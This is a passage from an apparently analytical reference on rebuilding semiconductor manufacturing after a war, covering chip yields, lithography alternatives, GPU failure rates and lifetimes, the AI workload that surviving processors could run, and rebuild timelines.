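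Yield, the share of chips that work, is a persistent problem. In 2024 TrendForce put the yield of an earlier Ascend processor at 20%, according to Asia Financial's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite*. Huawei has since made its logic dies (the separate pieces of silicon in a package) smaller. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. About 35% would work at 400 square millimetres, the size of each of the two dies in an Ascend 950. Using two small dies instead of one large one can therefore give nearly three times as many processors per wafer, provided workers test the dies before packaging.

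SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. Multi-patterning can't explain most of this difference, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used it too. 3DTested suggests SMIC may have too few of ASML's better immersion machines or a less efficient fab.

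People also learn more slowly in a slow fab. Newcomers who could bring defects down to a normal level in 14 months with eleven-week cycles would need almost four years with eight-month cycles.

### Five generations of processor

The table compares Nvidia processors made on five generations of chip process. The speeds are peak rates for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers in the first two rows and on 16-bit numbers in the others. The K40's speed comes from Wccftech and its power from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*. The V100's figures come from an Nvidia data sheet, and the rest are standard published specifications.

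| Process | Processor | Trillion operations per second | Billion operations per joule | Lithography | Number needed to match one B200 | Their total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 0.35 | 2.2 | Dry DUV | 6,500 | 1,000 kW |
| 28 nm | K40 (2013) | 4.3 | 18 | Immersion DUV, mostly single exposures | 520 | 120 kW |
| 12 nm | V100 (2017) | 125 | 420 | Immersion DUV, double patterning | 18 | 5.4 kW |
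| 7 nm | A100 (2020) | 312 | 780 | Immersion DUV, double and quadruple patterning | 7 | 2.9 kW |
| 4 nm | B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 2,250 | EUV and immersion DUV | 1 | 1 kW |

Without EUV, survivors would need about three times as much electricity for the same work if they could make a chip as good as an A100, and 120 times as much if they could only match the K40.

However, most of the gap between the K40 and the V100 comes from design. The V100 is less than four times as fast as the K40 on 32-bit numbers. The remaining factor of eight comes from special circuits that multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers at once, and a 28-nanometre fab could make such circuits too.

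Google did something similar in 2015 with its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28-nanometre chip that performed 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and was rated at 75 watts. It would take 49 TPUs to match a B200's 8-bit speed, and they would use only 3.7 kilowatts. The chip could run AI models but was not built to train them, and its memory was very slow.

### Memory and packaging

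A language model has to read most or all of its stored numbers, called weights, to produce each word or part of a word. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, a processor that reads four terabytes a second can make 40 passes through them each second. At the first TPU's 34 gigabytes a second, one pass would take about three seconds. The same pass can serve many users at once, so slow memory is less of a problem for a busy service than for a single long chain of reasoning.

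Survivors could divide a model among many chips, each with its own memory. A B200 reads eight terabytes a second from memory, so matching that speed would take about 235 of the old TPUs, nearly five times as many as the arithmetic alone requires. The chips would use almost 18 kilowatts and need a fast network between them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) largely solves this problem, but it is hard to make. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified it as the main limit on Huawei's production. Of the 1.5 million Ascend processors that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 have Chinese-made HBM. Half use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. China is short of HBM even though its industry is intact and has several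 memory makers, so memory would probably limit survivors elsewhere more than logic would.

The main difficulty is stacking the memory chips and connecting them to the processor. A B200 package combines two logic dies with eight memory stacks. If workers had a 95% chance of attaching each of the ten parts correctly, only about 60% of the packages would work, and every failure would waste good parts. Survivors could instead solder ordinary memory to a circuit board, as Google did with its first TPU. They might salvage that memory from old computers until a memory fab was running again.

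### Electron beams, stamps and a home-made chip

Some methods need no projected light at all. The speed of an electron-beam machine, which draws the pattern with a beam a few nanometres wide, depends on how much charge the resist needs:

writing time = charge per unit of area × area ÷ beam current

Suppose the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the pattern covers 30% of a processor of eight square centimetres, and the beam carries ten nanoamperes. One layer then takes about 6.7 hours, and 20 fine layers take five and a half days. The machine could print about 65 processors a year, of which perhaps 30 would work. At the same yield, one EUV machine could support 600,000 working processors a year.

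Electron-beam machines would be essential anyway, because mask makers use them to draw the masks for every optical process. Newer mask writers are much faster because they use about 250,000 beams at once, but they are designed to write on mask plates, not wafers.

Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which stamps the pattern into the resist. Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* gives the machine's finest line as 14 nanometres, about as fine as EUV can print. Canon shipped one to a research consortium in Texas in September 2024 (Canon, 2024). Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates* reports that one unit stamps about 25 wafers an hour, while EUV machines print 200 to 330. Running day and night, one unit could still print 20 layers on about 11,000 wafers a year, almost half of what one EUV machine would support after allowing for stoppages.

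Nanoimprint would therefore be fast enough after a war, but it might not be accurate enough, because nobody has shown that a nanoimprint machine can align the most demanding layers of a logic chip. The stamp also touches every wafer, so a particle stuck to it can damage one chip after another. Survivors who had such a machine could first use it for memory, which tolerates defects better because designers can include spare cells.

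People can also make very simple chips in a small workshop. In 2021, Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment. Its features were about 10 micrometres wide, similar to those of Intel's first microprocessor of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion. Such a workshop would be useful for teaching and for replacing a few simple parts, but it would still need wafers and chemicals, which Zeloof bought from the existing industry.

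### Who makes the older machines

ASML and Nikon were long the only makers of immersion machines for volume production, until a Chinese company recently joined them. Canon makes machines for coarser patterns. Its brochure (Canon 2020) lists models that use 365- or 248-nanometre light and print lines from about a micrometre down to 90 nanometres. Such machines are still in production, and Canon (2024) announced a new model that processes 130 small wafers an hour.

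Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and China make immersion machines, but only one company makes EUV machines, so survivors would be less likely to lose every immersion supplier than the only EUV supplier. If each country's immersion toolmaker had an independent 30% chance of surviving, there would be a 66% chance that at least one survived. The Chinese company would be the least experienced of the three, and SMIC achieved its results with ASML machines.

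Fabs around the world already have thousands of DUV machines, so survivors would have far more spare parts for them than for EUV machines. ASML still sells models for smaller wafers to customers replacing ageing equipment. Nikon (2025) has announced a device that measures each wafer and sends corrections to the lithography machine before exposure, even if another company made that machine. This could help a fab that had to combine machines from several sources.

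The rest of the supply chain is not much safer, because a DUV fab needs nearly the same materials and skills as an EUV fab. DUV resist has more suppliers than EUV resist, but many of them are in Japan. Multi-patterning also increases a fab's dependence on deposition and etching machines. In the quadruple-patterning experiment, for example, the silicon dioxide films came from ASM, another Dutch toolmaker. The supply chain is clearly simpler only at 28 nanometres and above, where fabs need little or no multi-patterning.

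Raaijmakers explains that leading-edge fabs already use DUV machines for their later layers. A cut-off fab in Arizona that lost its EUV machines might therefore be able to switch to a 7-nanometre process. It would need new masks, a detailed recipe and perhaps more etching machines, but no new type of lithography. A reasonable guess is that the switch would take an experienced team with TSMC's records two or three years.

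### How far back an AI could go

Suppose an AI needs as much arithmetic as 10,000 B200s can do. Those B200s would use 10 megawatts, not counting cooling and networks. Matching them would take about 72,000 A100s and 29 megawatts, or 180,000 V100s and 54 megawatts. A modest hydroelectric plant could supply enough power for either. It would take 5.2 million K40s and 1.2 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, to do the same arithmetic.

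If each wafer yielded 27 working V100-sized chips, making 180,000 of them at 12 nanometres would take fewer than 7,000 wafers. A fab that finished 2,000 wafers a month could make them in less than four months. The memory, circuit boards and network equipment for that many processors would take much longer to produce, so silicon would not be the main constraint.

Processes from 7 to about 16 nanometres could therefore support AI on a useful scale, including training new models, if survivors solved the memory problem. Specially designed 28-nanometre chips could run existing models, but training a large model on them would take far more chips and electricity. At 90 nanometres, even a well-designed chip would do little computing per unit of electricity.

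Chips made with 90-nanometre or older processes can control pumps, motors, power stations and radios. An AI would need them too, because its servers stop if the electronics in their power supplies and cooling systems fail. The first chips survivors made would therefore probably help an AI more by keeping its old processors running than by doing its calculations.

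## How long existing processors would last, and how much AI they could run

An AI would have to run on existing processors until someone could make suitable new ones. AI Impacts estimates that existing processors would last five to seven years, while Gwern estimates several decades. The difference matters only if the surviving data centres have electricity for computing and cooling throughout, which all the figures here assume.

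### Accounting, economic and physical life

A processor's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase cost. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use roughly five or six years. Owners can change this number even when the hardware hasn't changed. Many large technology companies lengthened it between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review, but in 2025 Amazon shortened it for some servers while Meta lengthened it again. Calcalist reports that Meta now uses seven years for some servers that don't run AI.

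Economic life ends when a processor no longer earns enough to cover its costs. The investor Michael Burry thinks this happens after two or three years, while Nvidia says its customers get four to six. Neither estimate would apply after a war that ended the supply of newer chips.

Physical life ends when the processor stops working and nobody can repair it. This is the only kind of lifespan that would matter to an AI without replacement processors, and companies publish the least data on it.

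### How a processor wears out

The current in a chip's thinnest wires slowly pushes metal atoms along with it, until a gap opens and the wire fails. Engineers call this electromigration and estimate its speed with Black's equation:

lifetime = A × j^(−n) × e^(E/kT)

A is a constant that depends on the type of wire, j is the current per unit of cross-sectional area, E is the energy needed to move an atom, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The exponent n is usually between 1 and 2. If n is 2, halving the current makes the wire last four times as long. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption in reliability testing, cooling the chip from 85°C to 65°C makes it last 3.8 times as long.

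Transistors also slow down with age, because electric charge gets trapped in the thin insulating layer inside each one. Eventually the chip can't run correctly at its original clock speed. High voltage and heat speed up this aging. An operator can often keep an aged chip in use by lowering its clock speed, but not if the insulating layer has broken down completely.

Solder joints connect materials that expand by different amounts, so they bend a little each time the processor warms up or cools down, and eventually crack. As a rough rule, halving the temperature swing lets a joint survive four times as many cycles. A processor that works steadily may therefore outlast one that does less work but keeps stopping and starting.

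When recent Nvidia processors detect a memory error they cannot correct, they stop using the affected row of memory and switch to a spare (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*). Once the spares for that part of the memory run out, further faults can disable the processor. Operators replace processors that keep reporting errors.

### What operators have measured

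Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024 is the best-known source of failure figures. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta used 16,000 H100s, and over 54 days faulty GPUs caused 148 unexpected interruptions and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each interruption had permanently disabled a processor, Meta would have lost about 9% of its processors a year. Many processors work again after a reset, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower.

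Meta's newer figures are better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. GPU memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions and faulty GPU computing caused 7.4%. With eight GPUs to a server, these two causes add up to about three faults a year for every 100 GPUs, or five if every fault in the "PCIe device" category, which also includes some drives, were a GPU fault.

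Other companies report much higher rates, but for whole machines. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, where many faults needed vendor repair. The phone maker vivo reduced its daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). The table shows what these rates would mean if every failure were permanent.

| Equipment | Reported rate | Share lost in a year without repairs |
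|---|---|---|
| Meta's GPUs and their memory, 2024 | 220 interruptions among 16,000 in 54 days | 9% |
| Meta's GPUs and their memory, 2026 | 30% of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 3% |
| IBM's AI clusters | 2–5% a month | 22–46% |
| vivo's GPU cluster, after improvements | 0.1% a day | 31% |

Processors evidently last far longer than unrepaired servers. In the IBM and vivo clusters, a technician might fix many faults by reseating a card or replacing a cable. Without a technician, an AI could lose a third of its machines in a year while most of their processors still worked.

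Records differ on how reliable the memory is. It was the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's newer job, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that memory errors made up 38.9% of the faults in ByteDance's large clusters. But Cui and colleagues studied two and a half years of records from Delta, a research computer in Illinois, and found that errors in GPU memory were over 30 times rarer than errors in the rest of the GPU hardware. Most of Delta's GPUs are older models that were busy about half the time or less. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, which explains part of the difference. The newest processors, which would do most of an AI's work, may therefore have the least reliable memory.

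A few bad machines cause a large share of failures. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. At vivo, machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. Survivors who kept good records could remove such machines in the first year or two, and the remaining machines would be more reliable than the average for the original group.

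Some of those numerical errors are silent data corruption, in which a processor gives a wrong answer without reporting a fault. *LLM-PRISM* reports that this caused six interruptions in Meta's 54 days, and that Google estimated one such event occurred every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. Worn processors would probably make these errors more often. An AI could run important calculations on two machines and compare the results, but this would halve the machines' output.

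### Fans, drives and cables

The parts around a processor may fail before it does. The bearings in server fans wear out, and makers commonly rate the fans for around 70,000 hours, or eight years, by which time they expect a tenth to have failed. The capacitors in power supplies slowly dry out, and do so faster when hot. Many of the newest AI servers use liquid cooling, so they also need pumps, seals and clean coolant.

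These parts caused few of the interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' figures, with cooling responsible for 0.3%, drives for 4.4%, and network switches and cables for 5.3%. But servers usually have spare fans and power supplies, and in a working data centre somebody replaces a broken one before the next fails. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often these parts would cause interruptions in a building that nobody maintains.

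Delta had eight complete outages in 855 days, none of them caused by GPU errors. Network problems caused three, file systems two, and maintenance two, and one followed power fluctuations from a tornado.

Network links rarely fail, but a large cluster has many of them. At Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month, or about 0.7% a year. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each such link lasted five years on average. The paper also describes parts that slow down without failing, which are harder to find and can delay every machine waiting for them.

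Drive problems could also destroy the AI model itself, because its weights are stored on the drives. Flash drives gradually lose data without power, and the industry standard requires a worn server drive to keep its data for only three months at 40°C. Salpekar and colleagues also describe a firmware fault that stopped drives from writing new data. Somebody would need to keep several copies of the weights, preferably on other media such as tape, and check them.

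Most of these parts would be easier to replace than a processor. A workshop could adapt a car radiator fan or build a crude power supply, and copper cables can replace optical ones over a few metres. Optical transceivers and flash drives contain chips, so replacements would have to come from other machines.

### How fast the stock would shrink

A simple model gives the number of working processors t years after the war:

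N(t) = N₀ × f × e^(−λt)

N₀ is the number before the war, f is the share that survives in places with power, and λ is the yearly failure rate. The value of f depends on the war, so it has to be an assumption. Half the surviving processors would fail in 0.693 ÷ λ years.

| Failure rate λ | Time to lose half | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 82% | 55% |
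| 9% a year | 7.7 years | 41% | 7% |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 14% | 0.2% |

At a 9% annual failure rate, the half-life is close to the AI Impacts figure, and at 2% it matches Gwern's estimate of "decades". Even at 9%, two-fifths of the processors still work after ten years, so a fleet can keep running at reduced capacity after most of its processors have failed.

The model is weak because it assumes a constant failure rate, whereas processors fail more often as they wear out. If the rate started at 2% a year and rose by two percentage points every year, half the processors would fail in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at a constant 2%. A low failure rate in the first few years is therefore weak evidence of how many processors would fail in the second decade.

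Hardly anyone has data on old AI processors because there are so few of them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chips shipped in the last two years provide most of the world's AI computing power. The oldest large group in its quarterly estimates is about 700,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022, which together provide only about 1% of the total.

An annual failure rate of 3 to 9% seems reasonable for processors in maintained servers in the first decade, which gives a half-life of about 8 to 23 years. After those ten years, wear could make the rate much higher.

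### Spares, storage and gentler running

An AI could make its processors last longer by using fewer of them at once. Suppose it has 200,000, runs 20,000 and stores the rest. If 9% of running processors and 2% of stored ones fail each year, it would need 1,800 replacements a year and could keep 20,000 running for about 55 years. If it ran all 200,000 from the start, it would be down to 20,000 after 26 years, though it would have done much more work by then.

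Electromigration and most transistor ageing stop in storage, but corrosion continues, so stored processors would need dry, sealed packaging. Someone would also have to install each replacement. Cui and colleagues calculate that even with normal repairs, a large system like Delta needs 5 to 20% more GPUs than its work requires, to cover for those out of service.

Running processors more slowly also helps. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. If an operator can lower both by 20%, the chip does 80% of the work on about half the switching power (0.8³). It also runs cooler, which slows most kinds of wear. However, slowing the chip would do little about firmware faults or manufacturing defects, which may cause many of the problems in young fleets.

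How much can be salvaged from broken machines depends on their design. In many servers, a technician can move a whole GPU module to another machine of the same type. High-bandwidth memory, however, is bonded into the same package as the processor, and nobody outside a specialised factory could replace a failed stack, so one failure can make a working processor useless.

### What 1% of the stock could run

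Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold AI processors equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that roughly 12 to 16 million of these were in operation. Epoch AI expresses other chips' performance in H100s by comparing their rated 8-bit operations per second. Most of its estimates for particular chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

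The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had increased 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026, so 20 million is a conservative estimate for any war from now on.

If 1% of those 20 million survived and had power, the AI would have the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. That is about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If they were all H100s, the chips would draw 140 megawatts, and the whole site perhaps twice that.

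An AI could have more than 1% of the stock if just one large campus escaped damage. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, at about 300,000 H100s, and the part of Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana that Anthropic uses at about 500,000. The same 1% would be much less useful if it were scattered over a thousand small server rooms.

The number of copies of a model that processors can run depends on how much text they can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated this output for Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on its index, running on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The table scales the result to 1% of the world's AI computing power and counts each stream of work that produces 35 tokens a second as one copy. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word.

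| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | All GB200 and GB300 chips, tokens per second | 1% of the whole stock, tokens per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 500 million | 14 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 150 million | 4.3 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 12.5 million | 360,000 |

Long inputs reduce the number so much because the model has to process all the text and keep the intermediate results in memory. Planning the repair of a power station is more like the last row of the table than the first.

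Even 360,000 may be too high, because the scaling assumes older processors are as good at this work as the newest ones. The leading companies also don't publish the size of their models. If a frontier model needed ten times as much computing as Kimi K2.6, 1% of the stock could run about 36,000 copies on long tasks. Losses of 9% a year would reduce that to about 15,000 after ten years, still several times the number of employees TSMC had in Arizona in 2024.

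An AI could keep running on far less hardware. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which fit into the memory of one server with eight H100s. At a constant failure rate of 9% a year, 200,000 processors would take 112 years to dwindle to eight. With the failure rate that starts at 2% and keeps rising, it would take about 31 years. In practice, failures of fans, drives and circuit boards would probably shut the servers down sooner. But if anyone maintained the machines at all, the AI would be much more likely to become slow and small than to stop within a few years.

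### Growing through better software

If software raises the output of each processor at a rate g while processors fail at a rate λ, total output changes at the rate g − λ. Software improvements of a little over 9% a year would offset a failure rate of 9% a year. At that failure rate, total output after five years would be about 20 times as high if software doubled the output of each processor every year, and 1.6 times as high if software raised it by 20% a year.

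Past progress gives no single figure for g. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Those falls partly reflect cheaper chips and stronger competition, neither of which would help an AI with a fixed stock of processors. Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for training also vary widely.

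Even perfect software would run the same model on the same chips at most 1.5 times as fast where arithmetic is the bottleneck, and 3.3 times as fast where moving data is. These limits come from Epoch AI's comparison of its calculations for Kimi's close relative, K2.5, with real tests, in which the chips achieved about 65% of their possible speed at arithmetic and 30% at moving data. Having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2, but Epoch AI's estimates already include this. Larger gains would have to come from models that do the same work with less computing.

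Finding such models also takes computing power. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final training of models. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, so progress during that period is an optimistic guide to progress with a shrinking stock of processors.

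Old hardware would disrupt training more than it would disrupt running a finished model. When a server fails, a service loses only the work on the machines that share its copy of the model, but most large training jobs stop on every machine and restart. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training. If age tripled the failure rate, a failure would come every six minutes, before the job could restart, and training would make no progress. Their method splits the GPUs into groups that can fail separately, which raises the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. An AI could also be trained on fewer processors. With 10,000 GPUs at the tripled rate, a failure would come about once an hour.

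An AI that moved half its processors to research would at first lose half its output. If the research doubled the efficiency of its software every year, it would regain its original output in about 14 months, even while losing 9% of its processors a year. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, regaining it would take seven and a half years.

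## How long the whole rebuild would take

Processors that survived the war would have to last until factories could make new ones. The closest direct estimates of how long that would take are for a much smaller disaster, the loss of Taiwan's chip industry.

### Replacing Taiwan in peacetime

The consulting firm BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2021), estimated that if Taiwan's foundries stopped permanently, building enough capacity in the rest of the world would take at least three years and $350 billion. The estimate is for peacetime and depends on toolmakers and chemical firms elsewhere filling the orders.

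Replacing the machines in three years is plausible. If half of the roughly 300 EUV machines in use at the end of 2025 were in Taiwan, and every other customer waited, ASML could replace them in about three years at its 2025 output of 48 a year. At the 80 a year it could make in 2027, it would need two years.

A forum post about a war over Taiwan gives a much more pessimistic estimate, with world chip output staying at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The post contains no calculation, but an interview in it suggests that the three-year estimate mainly covers buildings and machines, while the 15 years are largely for regaining skill. In the interview, an official of the same trade association says that companies might build new fabs in a few years, but without Taiwan's engineers they would have to relearn how to get good yields and would be at least a decade behind.

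Ordinary commercial expansion is slower than an emergency programme would be. Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity* reports that BCG and SIA later projected that, with government subsidies, the US share of world logic capacity below 10 nanometres would rise from zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032.

In all of these estimates, ASML and Zeiss are still working. For the destroyed case, even 15 years may be too optimistic.

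### How long a fab takes to build

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to first production. The table compares its regional averages with newer figures from McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain*, which gives one range for all of East Asia, and from the construction company Exyte, as reported by Semiconductor Digest.

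| Region | Construction start to first production (VerWey) | Construction start to volume production (McKinsey) | Permits and design to first production (Exyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | 28–32 months | – |
| South Korea | 20 months | 28–32 months | – |
| Taiwan | 22 months | 28–32 months | 20 months (one very large fab) |
| China | 23 months | 28–32 months | – |
| Europe | 23 months (with the Middle East) | 40–50 months | 34 months |
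| United States | 24 months (all the Americas) | Over 50 months for some | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia | 26 months | – | – |

VerWey's figures are lower partly because they include many small, old fabs. His average for the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. He attributes some of the difference to permits, which a government could waive after a war.

Experienced builders would be harder to find. An Exyte manager told Semiconductor Digest that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out about half of the details found in Western ones, because the builders do this work every day. One large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, equivalent to 7,500 to 10,000 people working full time for two years. They have to connect about 2,000 machines to power, water, gases and drains, with about 50 connections per machine.

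### The recoveries at Naka

Repairing a damaged fab can be much faster than building a new one, if enough people help. The Renesas plant at Naka, north of Tokyo, has recovered from two disasters.

The first was the earthquake of March 2011. *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) describes collapsed walls and ceilings and hundreds of damaged machines. Ten days after the earthquake, Renesas expected to need six months to resume mass production, but it took less than three. Carmakers, toolmakers, builders and other companies sent up to 2,500 people a day, who worked around the clock on many repairs at once. Renesas had test wafers running after six weeks and expected shipments to return to normal at the end of September, with its other factories and outside foundries making some of the chips (Renesas, 2011).

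Even with Japan's economy mostly working, supplying the site was difficult. Trains had stopped and petrol was unavailable, according to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011).

An entry in ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, evidently describes the same plant. It records that more than 2,500 people worked for two months and that the plant returned to full production after six months. Those two months of work amount to about 150,000 person-days. An isolated crew of 300 would need about 500 days to do the same work, even if it had every skill and spare part.

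The second disaster, a fire on 19 March 2021, destroyed 23 machines, according to Verdict. As many as 1,600 outside helpers a day restored the clean room in three weeks (Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021)). Production restarted after four weeks, but output only returned to its old level on 24 June, 14 weeks after the fire (Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021)). The plant had reached 88% of that level by the end of May and was waiting for one last polishing machine, which had arrived on 27 May (Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021)).

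Naka made chips with features of 40 nanometres and above, so neither repair involved an EUV machine. Both recoveries also relied on thousands of helpers and willing suppliers, so they are a poor guide to recovery at a fab that has neither.

### The critical path

Tasks done at the same time take as long as the longest of them, while tasks that must be done one after another take the sum of their times. The longest chain of dependent tasks sets the finishing date, and planners call it the critical path.

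Suppose a company orders machines on the day it starts building a fab. The building takes 20 months. The machines take 30 months to arrive, the longest lead time that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports for late 2022, during a chip shortage. Installing and adjusting the machines takes another 12 months, and producing the first finished chips takes four more. The total is 46 months (30 + 12 + 4). Finishing the building ten months sooner would save no time. Getting the machines 15 months sooner would save only ten months, because the company would then be waiting for the building.

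Extra help therefore shortens the rebuild only if it speeds up work on the critical path. At Naka in June 2021, another thousand cleaners would not have made the polishing machine ready any sooner.

### Five hundred inputs

Chipmakers depend on thousands of companies across several continents for machines, supplies and services, according to *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023). Suppose that only 500 inputs are essential, and that survivors have a 99% chance of restoring each within five years. The chance that they restore all 500 in time is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If the chance for each input is 99.9%, the chance of restoring them all rises to 61%.

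This calculation looks worse for the survivors than it is, for three reasons.

A rebuild that misses a five-year deadline could still succeed later. If each of the 500 inputs has a 99% chance of returning within five years, an average of five would still be missing at that point, and survivors could put all their spare engineers on those five. If each input has the same chance of returning in any given month, the last of the 500 arrives after an average of 7.4 years. With 50 inputs the average is 4.9 years, so ten times as many inputs add only two and a half years. A few exceptionally slow inputs, such as EUV mirrors, can easily matter more than the total number of inputs.

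Failures also have common causes. If the 500 inputs come from 20 regions, 25 from each, and each region recovers or fails as a whole, the chance of having all 500 after five years is 82% (0.99^20). But each region that failed would leave 25 inputs missing.

Finally, many inputs have substitutes. If each has a backup that works nine times out of ten, the chance of having neither the input nor a working backup is 0.1% instead of 1%, which again gives 61%. In the economic model in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a sudden shortage can at first stop everyone who uses an input, but rising prices later direct what is left to the most valuable uses. A government could also direct supplies to those uses by rationing.

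Toyota faced a similar problem after the 2011 earthquake. Matsuo reports that the company needed a week just to list 500 parts that would be hard to get. Of these, 150 were still missing in April and 30 in May. Yet from 18 April, all 17 of Toyota's Japanese plants were running at half capacity. Toyota could do this because different cars need different parts, and it began with three popular hybrid models. A chip line has less flexibility, because each wafer must go through every step.

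Toyota had bought electronics from several competing suppliers to reduce risk, but it found that all of them got the same control chips from Naka.

### What the timelines assume

The next three tables give this reference's own estimated ranges, in years, which no study has tested. They are based on the peacetime figures above and the earlier estimates for machines, materials and skills. Each timeline starts when a government commits to making leading-edge chips again and ends with the first working AI processors, made in small numbers. The low end of each total is the sum of the shortest times and the high end is the sum of the longest, so the true figure would probably lie well inside the range.

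"Capable AI" here means AI that is as good as the best engineers at reading records, finding faults and designing parts. It runs on surviving processors and works through people, with few robots. Physical work limits how much time it can save. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, expresses this for ordinary chip projects:

new time ÷ old time = h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …

Each w is a stage's share of the original time, s is how many times faster that stage becomes, and h is the extra time spent on checking. In Wang's middle scenario, AI makes design four times as fast and verification twice as fast, but manufacturing only 3% faster, so the whole project takes 32% less time. Wang's inputs are hypothetical, but the formula is ordinary arithmetic.

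The timelines use the same formula with simpler numbers. They assume that AI does the thinking five times as fast and doesn't change the time physical work takes. In stages that are largely engineering and learning, thinking takes up half the time, so those stages take 60% as long (0.5 + 0.5/5). In mainly physical stages, thinking takes up a quarter of the time, so they take 80% as long. Making the first processors takes as long as it would without AI. The decimals are included only to help readers follow the sums.

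### Cut-off fabs

| Stage | Order | People alone | With capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace missing chemicals and gases | First | 1–3 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Find or refurbish EUV spare parts | At the same time | 1–4 | 0.8–3.2 |
| Restart the fab and restore its yield | Next | 1–2 | 0.6–1.2 |
| Make and package the first processors | Last | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| Total | | 2.5–7 | 1.9–5.4 |

The upper figure for chemicals comes from an example in the BCG and SIA study. Japan, Russia and South Korea supplied 88% of the world's C4F6, an etching gas that a plant cannot replace once its process is set up for it. If one of these countries permanently stopped supplying it, building new capacity elsewhere would take two to three years.

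The estimate for spare parts assumes that some of ASML's suppliers or repair shops still work and can get parts to the fab. If parts never arrived, the fab would have to use DUV machines instead. The last stage assumes that survivors can salvage or make suitable memory. Otherwise, memory rather than lithography might determine how long the rebuild takes.

### Unstaffed fabs

| Stage | Order | People alone | With capable AI |
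|---|---|---|---|
| Make the building safe and restore the machines | First | 1–3 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Restart the suppliers, including makers of EUV parts | At the same time | 3–8 | 2.4–6.4 |
| Learn to run the process | Next | 5–10 | 3–6 |
| Make and package the first processors | Last | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| Total | | 8.5–19 | 5.9–13.4 |

Rebuilding the suppliers would take longer than rebuilding the fab because many of them would have lost their staff too, and each has its own unwritten methods. Learning is the longest stage, and the time estimated for it assumes that engineers from older fabs have the records.

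### A destroyed industry

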